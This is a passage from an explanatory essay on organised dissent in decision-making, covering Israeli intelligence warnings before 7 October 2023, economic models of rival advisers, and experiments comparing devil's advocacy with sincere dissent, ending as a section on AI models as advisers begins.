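More specific warnings came from people of much lower rank. In 2018 and 2022 Israel had obtained versions of a Hamas plan for a mass ground attack, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall". In late September or early October 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, emailed senior intelligence officers that Jericho Wall was "no longer a plan only on paper". A paper by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which identifies her only as "V", quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

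V was writing about the plan itself for a small circle of officers, while the head of the unit reached ministers with an argument about regional diplomacy. Combining the two would have made a much stronger case, and the unit was a natural place to do it because its job is to find evidence against the accepted view. The Times of Israel's summary gives no sign that the head of the unit knew about V's work.

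His letter should be read with some caution, because he wrote it after the attack, when he had reason to show that he had given warning. But he named dates and said the notes had gone to all the decision-makers, so many people could have contradicted him. Specialists writing later do not seem to have taken his warnings into account. Bar-Joseph states that, as far as anyone knows, nobody of middle or senior rank disputed the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas. Kuperwasser writes in a later Hebrew chapter, *The Perfect Storm That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October*, that it is not known whether the unit published a different view of Hamas's intentions in Gaza, but that if it did, that view influenced no one.

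The army gave journalists a summary of its own inquiry in February 2025. Bar-Joseph quotes its finding that the culture of intelligence research lacked criticism, doubt and argument, but he reports nothing from it about the September notes, so the inquiry does not settle the matter. The officer probably gave the warnings he described, though they seem to have made very little impression.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

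Military intelligence appears to have bypassed the unit during the same weeks. Kuperwasser recounts that about a fortnight before the attack, the head of the Southern Command, Major General Yaron Finkelman, asked military intelligence to recheck its assessment of Hamas. It gave the task to the head of the Palestinian section in its research division, who found no reason to change the assessment. As with the CIA's planners before the Bay of Pigs, the people who had made the judgement also reviewed it. Yet at almost the same time, the head of the unit was circulating the opposite view.

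The warnings reached senior people, including the head of military intelligence, who heard one in person. The direct route that the unit was given after 1973 therefore seems to have worked, but it could not make anyone reconsider. Between March and July that year, military intelligence also warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in four letters that Israel's internal divisions were weakening its power to deter attack. According to Bar-Joseph, Netanyahu refused to accept such warnings. Kuperwasser notes that the letters did not include Gaza among the places from which an attack might come.

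Another explanation is that the unit shared the prevailing assumption about Hamas. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the inquiry traced this misunderstanding back decades, and that it led officers to underestimate both Hamas's intentions and its capabilities. The head of the unit clearly disputed the belief about Hamas's intentions, but the passages Channel 12 quoted from his notes do not challenge the belief that Hamas was unable to mount a large ground attack. He may have shared that belief, or disputed it in parts of the notes that Channel 12 did not quote.

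The competing assessments that the Agranat Commission had wanted did not correct the mistake either. Kuperwasser counts at least five bodies with some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, and all of them failed. They used similar information and methods, and advisers who do so tend to go wrong on the same questions and miss one another's mistakes.

Constant dissent may also have weakened the unit's warnings. In 2007 Kuperwasser wrote that its conclusions received strong consideration, but in the later chapter he says that its influence had declined over the years, mainly because everyone knew that the opposing view it presented was not necessarily its own. This resembles the domesticated dissent of the Vietnam years. A unit whose duty is to argue the opposite will warn of war in safe years as well as dangerous ones, so its readers learn little from another warning. In September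 2023 they had only the unit head's reasons to judge whether he was really alarmed or was doing his job.

V's case suggests that this was not the main problem. Officers dismissed her too, although she was a sincere dissenter with detailed evidence. Her rank and small audience may partly explain that, but sources in military intelligence told The Jerusalem Post that officers rejected contrary information or reinterpreted it to fit the accepted view. Confidence in that view is therefore the better explanation, though the unit's reduced standing probably made its objections easier to dismiss. Records from the 1980s and 2010s of how often analysts changed papers after the unit criticised them would show how far its influence had fallen.

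### Reforms since the attack

The inquiry recommended changes in military intelligence to encourage "openness, skepticism, listening, learning", according to PBS's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7 and says it underestimated Hamas*. Eyal Zamir, who became chief of staff in 2025, appointed an independent committee of experts. Israel National News reports that the committee advised the army to continue reforming the intelligence directorate, with early warning as a top priority. Kuperwasser writes that military intelligence and the Shin Bet, the internal security service, have begun to strengthen their internal checks on assessments. He also suggests considering a larger change, which would give a national body a share of the responsibility for strategic assessment.

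Some of his proposals would make analysts express more of the doubt themselves. He wants every assessment to explain how its writers reached their conclusion, what worries them about it, and how likely the alternatives are. On the night before the attack, for example, analysts might have seen a 30 per cent chance that the signs pointed to a limited ground attack, and a 30 per cent chance that any such attack was imminent. Together these give a 9 per cent chance of an imminent attack (0.3 times 0.3), which would have justified extensive precautions. A commander who sees that figure has a reason to act without hearing from a devil's advocate, even if the analysts' main conclusion is reassuring.

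Kuperwasser also recommends using artificial intelligence to search old files and look for contradictions between new information and accepted beliefs. He thinks this would probably have forced analysts to consider Jericho Wall, which the head of research did not know about. The software would help with the unit's shortage of readers, but officers could still dismiss what it found, as they dismissed V.

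Dozens of active reservists in Israeli military intelligence, including lieutenant colonels, have written to the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, to complain that the army still silences dissent and has not carried out reforms since the October 7 attack. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that they asked for a meeting to present their evidence.

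## Formal models of rival advisers

Israel's experience in 2023 suggests that having several advisers protects a leader only under certain conditions. Since the 1980s, economists have tried to state those conditions with mathematical models. The models leave out fear, friendship and rank, but they let economists change one assumption at a time and see what follows.

### Errors that advisers share

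Suppose a plan has a serious flaw, and each of two advisers has a probability p of missing it. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability p². For p = 0.3 that is 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one adviser.

Advisers who read the same reports tend to miss the same flaws. The correlation r measures this. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always err together. The probability that both miss the flaw is then

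p² + r·p(1 − p)

To see why, suppose the two advisers rely on one source on a fraction r of occasions, so they miss or catch the flaw together, and otherwise work separately. If each misses the flaw with probability p, both miss it with probability r·p + (1 − r)·p², which is the same formula rearranged. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.6, that probability is 21.6 per cent.

At that correlation, the second adviser catches only 28 per cent of the flaws that the first one misses, instead of 70 per cent. A much weaker adviser who misses 70 per cent of all flaws, but independently of the first, would be slightly more useful, because the two together would miss only 21 per cent (0.3 times 0.7). A mayor who already has a good engineer may therefore gain more from a mediocre hydrologist with separate measurements than from another good engineer.

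More advisers of the same kind help very little. If all of them share a source on 60 per cent of occasions, five advisers will all miss the flaw 18.1 per cent of the time, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 18 per cent. Five independent advisers would all miss it about once in 400 cases. Nobody knows what r was for Kennedy's advisers, although researchers have measured it for AI models.

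The formula covers only missed flaws, but advisers also object to sound plans. If each of two independent advisers objects to 20 per cent of sound plans, the leader hears at least one objection to 36 per cent of them. If the leader starts ignoring objections because of these false alarms, the advisers no longer protect against flawed plans.

### Facts that the decision-maker can check

An adviser who notices a flaw may prefer to keep quiet about it. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied advisers who can hide evidence but cannot forge it. They found that competition between such advisers may be unnecessary to bring out everything relevant if the decision-maker is shrewd and well informed, and that, contrary to a common assumption, it is generally not enough if the decision-maker is neither.

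Suppose the mayor knows that the chief engineer, who wants a flood wall, has a test report grading the design from 1 to 5. An engineer with a 5 will show it. If the engineer shows nothing, the mayor concludes that the grade is 4 or lower, so an engineer with a 4 will want to show it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until the mayor treats silence as a 1. The mayor can therefore learn the grade from one biased adviser, but only if the mayor knows that the report exists and what the engineer wants.

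A naive mayor believes whatever evidence appears and concludes nothing from silence. Opposed advisers can still lead this mayor to the right choice if, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the condition, at least one adviser wants the facts known, whatever they turn out to be. If the treasurer opposes the wall and, like the engineer, has the test report, the treasurer will reveal a bad grade and the engineer a good one. The mayor learns the grade even though both advisers are selective, because each has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

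The decision-maker also has to understand the evidence. Churchill had both Lindemann's and Tizard's figures in writing, but to him they were little better than claims he could not verify.

### Claims that the decision-maker cannot check

Economists call claims "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, analysed a decision-maker who hears two experts in turn. Both experts know the facts, but each wants a different decision from the one the decision-maker would choose. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting both has no benefit if the experts are biased in the same direction. If the engineer wants the wall a metre too high and a builder wants it two metres too high, the builder has no reason to correct the engineer's exaggeration.

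A treasurer who wants a lower wall has a reason to contradict the engineer, and an engineer who expects to be contradicted gains less by exaggerating. Even so, one statement from each does not reveal the whole truth. Krishna and Morgan showed that a longer debate, in which the experts can rebut each other, may reveal it.

Both experts in this model know the same facts, so its conclusions about like-minded advisers may not apply when advisers have different information. For example, two engineers who both favour the wall may still be worth hearing if they have measured different stretches of the river.

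Vaccari (2022) points out in *Efficient Communication in Organizations* that when the choice is yes or no and advisers face no penalty for lying, they are believable only when they recommend the option they are biased against. The mayor should therefore take notice if the engineer, who is biased toward building the wall, advises against it.

Consulting more experts can even backfire. *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, by Thordal-Le Quement, models a decision-maker who pays to consult experts one at a time and cannot tell which are biased. A biased expert wants to end the search, and so imitates an honest one. The decision-maker can lose when more experts are available, and also when experts are more trustworthy, because imitating an honest expert is then a more effective way to end the search.

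### Why two advocates can cost less than one investigator

The advisers in these models already have their information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to motivate people who must first work to find it. They concluded that rewarding two people for arguing opposite causes can be cheaper than rewarding one person for investigating both.

Suppose the mayor must raise the flood budget, cut it or leave it alone. Evidence may exist for either change. If the mayor receives evidence for only one change, the mayor makes that change. If the mayor receives evidence for both or neither, the budget stays as it is. Each search for evidence costs the searcher $3,000 in time and effort and succeeds one time in four.

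The mayor would like to pay for hard work or good evidence, but cannot observe the work, and no court could decide whether the evidence was good enough to earn the fee. The mayor therefore ties the pay to the budget decision, which everyone can see.

If the mayor hires an advocate for each change, an advocate wins by finding evidence when the rival finds none, which has a probability of 0.25 times 0.75, or 18.75 per cent. A $16,000 bonus for winning is therefore worth $3,000 on average, which just covers the cost of the search. The two advocates together cost the mayor $6,000 on average. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, give the general formula for the bonus as K / [x(1 − x)], where K is the cost of a search and x its chance of success.

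Now suppose the mayor hires one investigator, who decides in advance how many searches to make and gets a bonus if the budget rises or falls.

| Investigator's choice | Chance of a bonus | Average profit with a $16,000 bonus | Average profit with a $24,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Search for one cause | 25% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Search for both | 37.5% | $0 | $3,000 |

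With the $16,000 bonus, the investigator does better by stopping after one search. To make a second search worthwhile, the mayor has to offer $24,000, which costs $9,000 on average, 50% more than the advocates cost. The investigator needs the larger bonus because a second search could lose it, since evidence for a cut cancels evidence for an increase. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would not raise the chance of a bonus at all, so no bonus would be large enough. Paying for an unchanged budget would not help either, because the investigator could earn that money by doing nothing.

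The investigator does only half the job despite having no opinion about the budget. But this result depends on tying rewards to decisions. An official who takes pride in a balanced report doesn't need such a bonus, although government careers often depend on whose proposals succeed.

Beniers and his colleagues pointed out that if one advocate finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright and can only bring about a draw, so the mayor must also pay for draws to keep the second advocate working. These payments sometimes reward advocates who have done nothing. It is cheaper to let the advocates work in turn and set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. Governments do something similar when spending ministries first argue for money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Working in turn takes longer, or gathers less evidence if time is short.

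Advocates also have a reason to hide what they find. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) modelled a single adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals but starts with a different opinion. They showed that the greater the difference, the harder the adviser works to find information, but the less of it the adviser reveals. A rival can help limit this concealment. Palumbo, in *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, found that letting advocates monitor each other reduces manipulation more efficiently than penalties do.

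### Deals between advisers

Rival advocates can protect a decision-maker only if they do not collude. If the two advocates in the budget example agree to share any bonus, they are in the same position as the single investigator with a $16,000 bonus, so they will make one search and split the $1,000 profit. A deal to hide evidence would hurt a naive mayor most, since a shrewd one may still be suspicious when both sides are silent.

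Vaccari asked which ways of consulting advisers still work when the advisers can make such deals. The advisers in his model know which of two actions is better for the decision-maker, and they can lie, but bigger lies take more resources. A manager who fabricates figures, for example, has to take staff away from useful work. Consulting two advisers separately in private works well if they cannot coordinate. It no longer works well if they talk beforehand, even if neither can make a binding promise. Consulting like-minded advisers in front of each other also fails.

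The only simple arrangement that works is to hear opposed advisers one after the other, with the second knowing what the first has said. The first speaker's report sets how much the second must prove to win. That burden is high enough that the second speaker would lose more by lying than they would gain by winning, but they would still gain by answering a false report from the first, so both tell the truth.

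By this reasoning, seeing his advisers one at a time would not have been enough to protect Johnson in late 1964, because they had already conferred. He needed to hear Ball's case and the reply to it in the same room, before the others settled on a recommendation.

Vaccari's advisers, however, face only one decision. Officials who work together for years can trade support across decisions. For example, the treasurer, who opposes the wall, could accept it in return for the engineer's support on next year's bridge.

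### Unequal advisers

One adviser often knows more than the other. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin compared an arbitrator who investigates a dispute personally with one who hears both parties. Hearing the parties was better even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as they were. The arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the side that probably knows more and treat its silence as a sign that the facts are against it.

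Unequal information therefore does less damage if the decision-maker knows about it and allows for it. The opposite happened at Johnson's meeting of 21 July 1965, where the burden of proof fell on Ball rather than the better-staffed McNamara.

Unequal money is harder to correct through reasoning, because the poorer side may never find the evidence. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that any given level of justice costs society less under the adversarial system. But each side can investigate only what it can afford, so a system in which the state controls the spending may still be better.

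Freeman (1969) raised the same problem in *Advocacy and Resource Allocation Decisions in the Public Sector*, after the Sierra Club, a conservation group, lost its tax-deductible status while campaigning against dams in the Grand Canyon. Suppose a dam would earn five companies $2 million each and cost a million other people $20 each. The losses are twice the gains, but each company has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while few of the others have reason to do more than sign a letter. Freeman expected decisions to favour the small, well-organised group. George's requirement that advocates have comparable resources is meant to prevent this.

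*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models two parties who gather evidence and may withhold some of it. Cross-examination can expose a party that is hiding something, but it can also make an honest party look evasive. If the honest party cannot explain itself afterwards, cross-examination changes which side wrong decisions favour but does not make them less frequent. It also gives both parties less reason to look for evidence, so decisions get worse. Letting the questioned party explain itself reduces errors for any given body of evidence, though the questioning may still discourage the parties from gathering evidence.

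### Biased decision-makers and missing options

Most of these models assume a decision-maker who wants to make the right choice. Better advice cannot help much if the decision-maker prefers the wrong choice, unless someone else can overturn the decision. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, considered judges whose preferences nobody can observe. A legal system can restrict such judges with rigid rules and use a neutral investigator, or it can give them wide discretion and let the opposing parties gather the evidence. The parties will manipulate some of the evidence, but the side harmed by an abusive decision will have a reason to challenge it.

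In *Information Provision and Monitoring of the Decision Maker*, Iossa and Palumbo traced this protection to appeals, which restrain a self-interested judge more effectively when the parties supply the information themselves. Presidents face no appeal court when they decide to go to war. An adviser who loses the argument can go to Congress or the press, but will then look disloyal.

The models also take the list of options as given. Freeman warned that two opposed sides may both suppress information about a third alternative, intentionally or not. Suppose the best answer to the town's flooding is storage ponds. An engineer who wants a wall and a treasurer who wants to spend nothing may both keep quiet about the ponds. If they do, Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails and a naive mayor never hears of them. The mayor can expect to hear about the ponds only if an adviser would gain from mentioning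 them. Rivalry sometimes gives advisers a reason to add an option. Freeman suggested that conservationists might propose a thermal power plant because it would weaken the case for a dam.

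## Laboratory experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Since the late 1960s, management researchers and psychologists have tested organised criticism by putting participants into small groups, giving some groups a critic or an opposing team, and comparing the results. Organised criticism has usually produced better decisions than a friendly search for agreement, but people seem to think less openly in response to a critic who has been assigned the role than to one who believes the argument.

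### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

In a field study of dialectical inquiry published in 1969, Richard Mason gave a company's managers a plan and a counter-plan that rested on opposite assumptions, hoping to expose what they were taking for granted and widen their view of the problem. Because he studied only one company, Mason could not tell what its managers would have decided without the counter-plan. In a 1981 article, Richard Cosier, who had run several experiments on the method, asked whether planners had accepted it too soon.

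Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since Mason's. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. One possible reason is that managers know enough about their own business to build a serious counter-plan, whereas students who have just read a short case may find it easier to criticise a plan than to invent one. Dialectical inquiry may also look better in the field studies because they seldom have a comparison group.

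In a 1986 experiment, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan asked groups of business students to analyse a company's situation and recommend a strategy. In the dialectical inquiry groups, half the members drew up a plan and the other half argued for one based on contrary assumptions. In the devil's advocacy groups, the other half only criticised that plan. The consensus groups talked freely and tried to agree. Judges rated the recommendations and underlying assumptions of both the dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups above those of the consensus groups, and rated the assumptions of the dialectical inquiry groups highest. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to work together again and to accept their group's decision.

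*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports a similar comparison among fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus, this time with no difference between them. Managers in the conflict groups reported rethinking their assumptions more, but they accepted their group's decision less. With practice, groups decided better and faster, and their members reacted more favourably, so some of the discomfort may come from unfamiliarity.

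A group can outperform its average member just by following its ablest one. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tested whether the conflict groups had done more than that. These groups made significantly better recommendations than their best individual members, so the argument had added something that no member brought to it. The consensus groups did not significantly outperform even their average member.

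Destler's objections to George's scheme suggest that the loss of acceptance would matter more in a government than in a classroom, because a better plan that departments carry out half-heartedly may achieve less than a mediocre one they support.

Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, found the opposite effect on satisfaction when they repeated the 1986 design with groups running a company in a computer game. Participants preferred both conflict methods to consensus, and found the structured debate in dialectical inquiry exhilarating. The experiment was very small, with only four groups of students and two of managers using each method. Its measure of good planning was also weak. The dialectical inquiry groups spent more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term thinking, but they did not report whether those companies made more money.

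Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry is clearly better than the other. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared them in 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, contrary to the 1986 result, but took longer. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research had shown that both methods improve performance over relying on an expert without any conflict, as when a mayor hears only the chief engineer.

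Charles Schwenk combined the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis in 1990. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite it as evidence that these techniques raise the quality of group decisions. They caution that the techniques also give a discussion more structure. A group that must write down its assumptions and answer objections in order might decide better for that reason alone.

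Experiments with online groups have had mixed results. Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* compared dialectical inquiry with a constructive form of consensus among people who communicated by computer, and found no difference in how effective their decisions were. In *When Instructions Based on Constructive Controversy Boost Synergy in Online Groups*, 125 people did a task alone and then tried to reach a consensus in groups by video call. Groups given instructions on how to disagree constructively outperformed their best member more often than groups without instructions. Nobody was assigned to play the critic, which suggests that a leader can get some of the benefit of assigned dissent by teaching everyone how to argue.

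### Sincere and role-played dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an assigned critic could stimulate a group the way a real dissenter does. She and several colleagues tested this in two studies published in 2001. In both, they kept the critic's arguments identical and changed only what the listeners knew about the person making them.

Nemeth describes the studies in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants sat in groups of four with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much to award an injured person for pain and suffering. They chose from eight bands, the lowest being $1 to $75,000 and the highest more than $525,000, and all the participants favoured less than $150,000. The messages they received from the other members were scripted. In some groups everyone agreed, while in others one member argued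 for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers separated participants' own thoughts from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted whether each thought supported the participant's position. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original view than those who had faced the sincere dissenter.

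A leader who appoints a devil's advocate may therefore leave the meeting more confident in the plan without having examined it any better. James Thomson suspected something similar of the officials who listened to George Ball on Vietnam.

One possible reason is that listeners doubt that a devil's advocate is sincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with three kinds of advocate. Groups did not know the first kind's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument, and knew that the third agreed with it. Each group discussed a management problem for eight rounds while the experimenters' accomplice typed objections from the same script. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could.

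Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. It made no difference whether the advocate believed the argument. The third advocate was known to hold the same opinion as the sincere dissenter and used the same words, but the benefit disappeared because the experimenter had asked for the argument. President Johnson put Ball in much the same position by labeling him a "devil's advocate." The result suggests that a leader cannot gain the benefit of sincere dissent by choosing a devil's advocate who already agrees with the case.

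Nemeth suggests that playing a role does not show the courage of dissenting unasked, and that listeners behave differently with an assigned dissenter because they cannot persuade an actor to change sides. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger can free others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

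These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and did not establish whether anyone made a better decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues question whether more creative solutions are necessarily better. A longer list of ideas may be of little use to a president choosing between two military plans.

The script also removed any difference in how hard the two kinds of critic try. In Business Standard's *Book Extract*, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie argue that a devil's advocate gains little by pressing an unpopular case, so often lets the group refute it. If they are right, most assigned critics will do worse than Nemeth's. But some assigned critics can also gather evidence. The Catholic Church's promoter of the faith could call witnesses and demand documents, and new evidence may change minds even if nobody thinks the critic is sincere.

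In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared sincere and assigned dissent with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They first asked each person which option they preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how far the groups looked for information supporting the option they already favoured.

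Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this one-sided search. Confidence helped to explain the difference. People who are sure they are right have little reason to look for contrary evidence. The study is closer to government decision-making than Nemeth's because the participants had jobs and talked to one another, and because a biased search for information can spoil a decision before any argument begins.

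These results are consistent with the experiments of the 1980s. A devil's advocate can help a group that is only trying to agree and still be less useful than a member who really disagrees. A leader who has both a willing dissenter and an official who could play the critic should listen to the dissenter.

### Facts that only one member knows

Advisers usually know different things, and a group can go wrong even if its members together have all the facts they need. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that members hold individually. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when all the members had all the information. When the researchers divided the information into a hidden profile, only 18 per cent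 did.

Groups fail at these tasks for two reasons. Members often start by comparing preferences and settle on the most popular option before they have exchanged much information. When they do discuss the facts, those that everybody knows come up more often because more people can mention them, and each member tends to mention facts that support their own choice.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but groups with two opposing factions solved the problem 12 per cent of the time, while groups that agreed solved it 24 per cent of the time. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected that the experiment had not tested the idea properly. Other studies had a different fault, because their groups with more disagreement were also more likely to include somebody who was right from the start.

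They designed a task that separated the two. Students in groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, each with ten good or bad attributes. Candidate C was the best, with seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student received only part of this information, in which C had three good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and two bad. Most students therefore preferred one of the other candidates.

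The researchers asked for these preferences before forming the groups so that they could put together people who agreed or people who disagreed. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member had some unique information. Each group had to decide unanimously, and its members could win a voucher for a music CD if they chose correctly. The results cover 135 groups.

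| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed brought up 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 54 per cent in groups that agreed, and talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15. One of the groups that agreed mentioned no facts and stopped after comparing preferences. The result was the same whether one member disagreed with two others or all three preferred different candidates.

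The evidence that disagreement helps when every member is wrong rests on small numbers. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had chosen C, the difference between 7 and 26 per cent would no longer have been statistically significant. There is much stronger evidence that groups benefit from having a member who is right. However, the researchers could not randomly assign who preferred C, so some of this benefit may have arisen because those students were better at weighing the evidence.

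A dissenter who was right failed to convince the group in 16 of 42 cases, although nobody outranked anyone else or had a reason to defend the wrong candidate. Every group whose members had all the information chose correctly. This supports George's view that a custodian should even out the advocates' information as well as their speaking time. Israeli military intelligence had a similar problem in September 2023, when apparently nobody combined the two dissenters' warnings about Hamas.

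### Intelligence analysts and working teams

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts structured techniques for avoiding bias, including devil's advocacy. In another of these techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses, a single analyst does some of the work of opposing advisers. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks how well each piece fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

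Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. There was mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour what supports an existing belief), and the technique may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

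The experiment tested only one task, with analysts who worked alone. But the result fits Gray's doubts about the medieval debates over sainthood, in which the same people argued both sides. Filling in a grid does not give an analyst another person's perspective, and a colleague who believed a different explanation might have noticed the analyst's wrong entries.

American intelligence agencies have little evidence of their own about whether such techniques work. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study, Artner, Girven and Bruce report that the agencies increasingly use structured techniques but do not systematically evaluate them. In a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used them considered a broader range of possible outcomes. But better analysts may be more inclined to use the techniques,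 so the study recommends controlled experiments under realistic conditions.

Studies of working teams are less encouraging about disagreement than the experiments are. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, combined about 200 samples of teams, including students and employees, to measure the correlation between conflict and performance on a scale from −1 to 1.

| What team members disagreed about | Average correlation with performance |
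|---|---|
| The content and goals of the work | −0.09 |
| Personal differences | −0.28 |
| How to organise the work | −0.33 |
| Status within the team | −0.38 |

Arguments about the work itself, the kind that multiple advocacy tries to encourage, were associated with slightly worse performance on average. But Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80 per cent of settings, so such arguments go with clearly better performance in some teams and much worse performance in others. The correlation was more negative in samples where these arguments tended to occur alongside personal conflict. It was also more negative for a team's general effectiveness than for the quality of its decisions.

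A team that is already failing has more to argue about, so these correlations do not show that arguing makes teams worse. The link was stronger when members rated their own team's performance, perhaps because people who dislike the atmosphere also rate the team poorly. Still, cabinet members compete for status and influence, and the results suggest that a president who invites argument about policy should worry about whether advisers can keep it separate from that competition.

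### From student groups to cabinets

An experimenter can give two groups the same problem and the same objections and change only one thing, which is impossible with a real war. If people discount objections they would otherwise have considered, just because someone asked the speaker to raise them, cabinet members probably do so too, since high office doesn't make people immune. The managers who took part in the 1989 and 2002 studies gave broadly similar results to students.

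In a cabinet, unlike in most of these groups, a superior decides. The students who chose a pilot had to agree unanimously, so a dissenter had to persuade everyone. Fjermestad finds that leadership is clearly part of the field studies but missing from the experiments. A leader could make dissent more powerful, because a dissenter needs to convince only one person, who can overrule the rest. Kennedy overruled nearly all his advisers on the missile trade in 1962. But a leader could also make dissent much weaker just by revealing a preference.

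Students also risk almost nothing by dissenting. In Nemeth's second study the dissenter was the experimenters' accomplice, and in the hidden-profile experiment nobody's career depended on which pilot the group chose. These studies measure the effect of sincere dissent once somebody has voiced it, but they cannot show how many officials would do so. Hubert Humphrey's exclusion from Johnson's meetings on Vietnam gave others a good reason to stay quiet. When sincere dissenters are too frightened to speak, the alternative to a devil's advocate is silence. It is then more relevant that devil's advocacy usually works better than consensus groups than that it works less well than sincere dissent.

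Officials can build support in more ways than the people in Nemeth's experiments, who could communicate only through a computer that the researchers controlled. Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer (2016), in *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups*, found that private channels can help a minority influence an online group. In government, the majority can use private channels too, as Johnson's advisers did over bombing North Vietnam.

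The students in the hidden-profile experiment all wanted to find the best pilot, and failed to share facts only because of how conversation works. Cabinet advisers also speak for departments with their own interests, so they may withhold facts on purpose. Problems in government also seldom have an answer that everyone will recognise once the facts are known. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, which found that groups did better on problems with a correct answer than when they were seeking a consensus of opinion. Experiments in which one pilot is the correct choice may therefore make pooling information look more useful than it would be in a dispute about values, such as how much humiliation to risk in Vietnam.

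Departments, however, give dissenters staff, evidence and a reason to persist, all of which students in an experiment lack. Sunstein and Hastie recommend assigning roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters, which is close to multiple advocacy. An official in such a role is asked to present what they know and does not have to pretend to hold an opinion. Nemeth's experiments did not test that arrangement, so it is unclear whether listeners would discount these officials as they discounted the devil's advocates.

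Chanin and Simko complained that a one-off case compresses a whole planning cycle into a single session. The managers in the 1989 study improved with practice, but Israel's devil's advocate unit had been working for much longer when Kuperwasser judged that its influence had faded. To test whether listeners grow tired of a permanent critic, researchers would have to keep the same group together for many decisions, let the critic object to a long run of sound plans, and then see whether anyone listened when a plan was bad.

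## AI models as competing advisers

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write an argument for either side of almost any question in seconds. It has no career to protect, so nobody needs to persuade it to speak up. A mayor could therefore have one critic, or ten, for every plan. But the mayor may be no more able to check a model's reasoning than Churchill was to check Lindemann's calculation, and all ten models may make the same mistake.

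### How AI debate works

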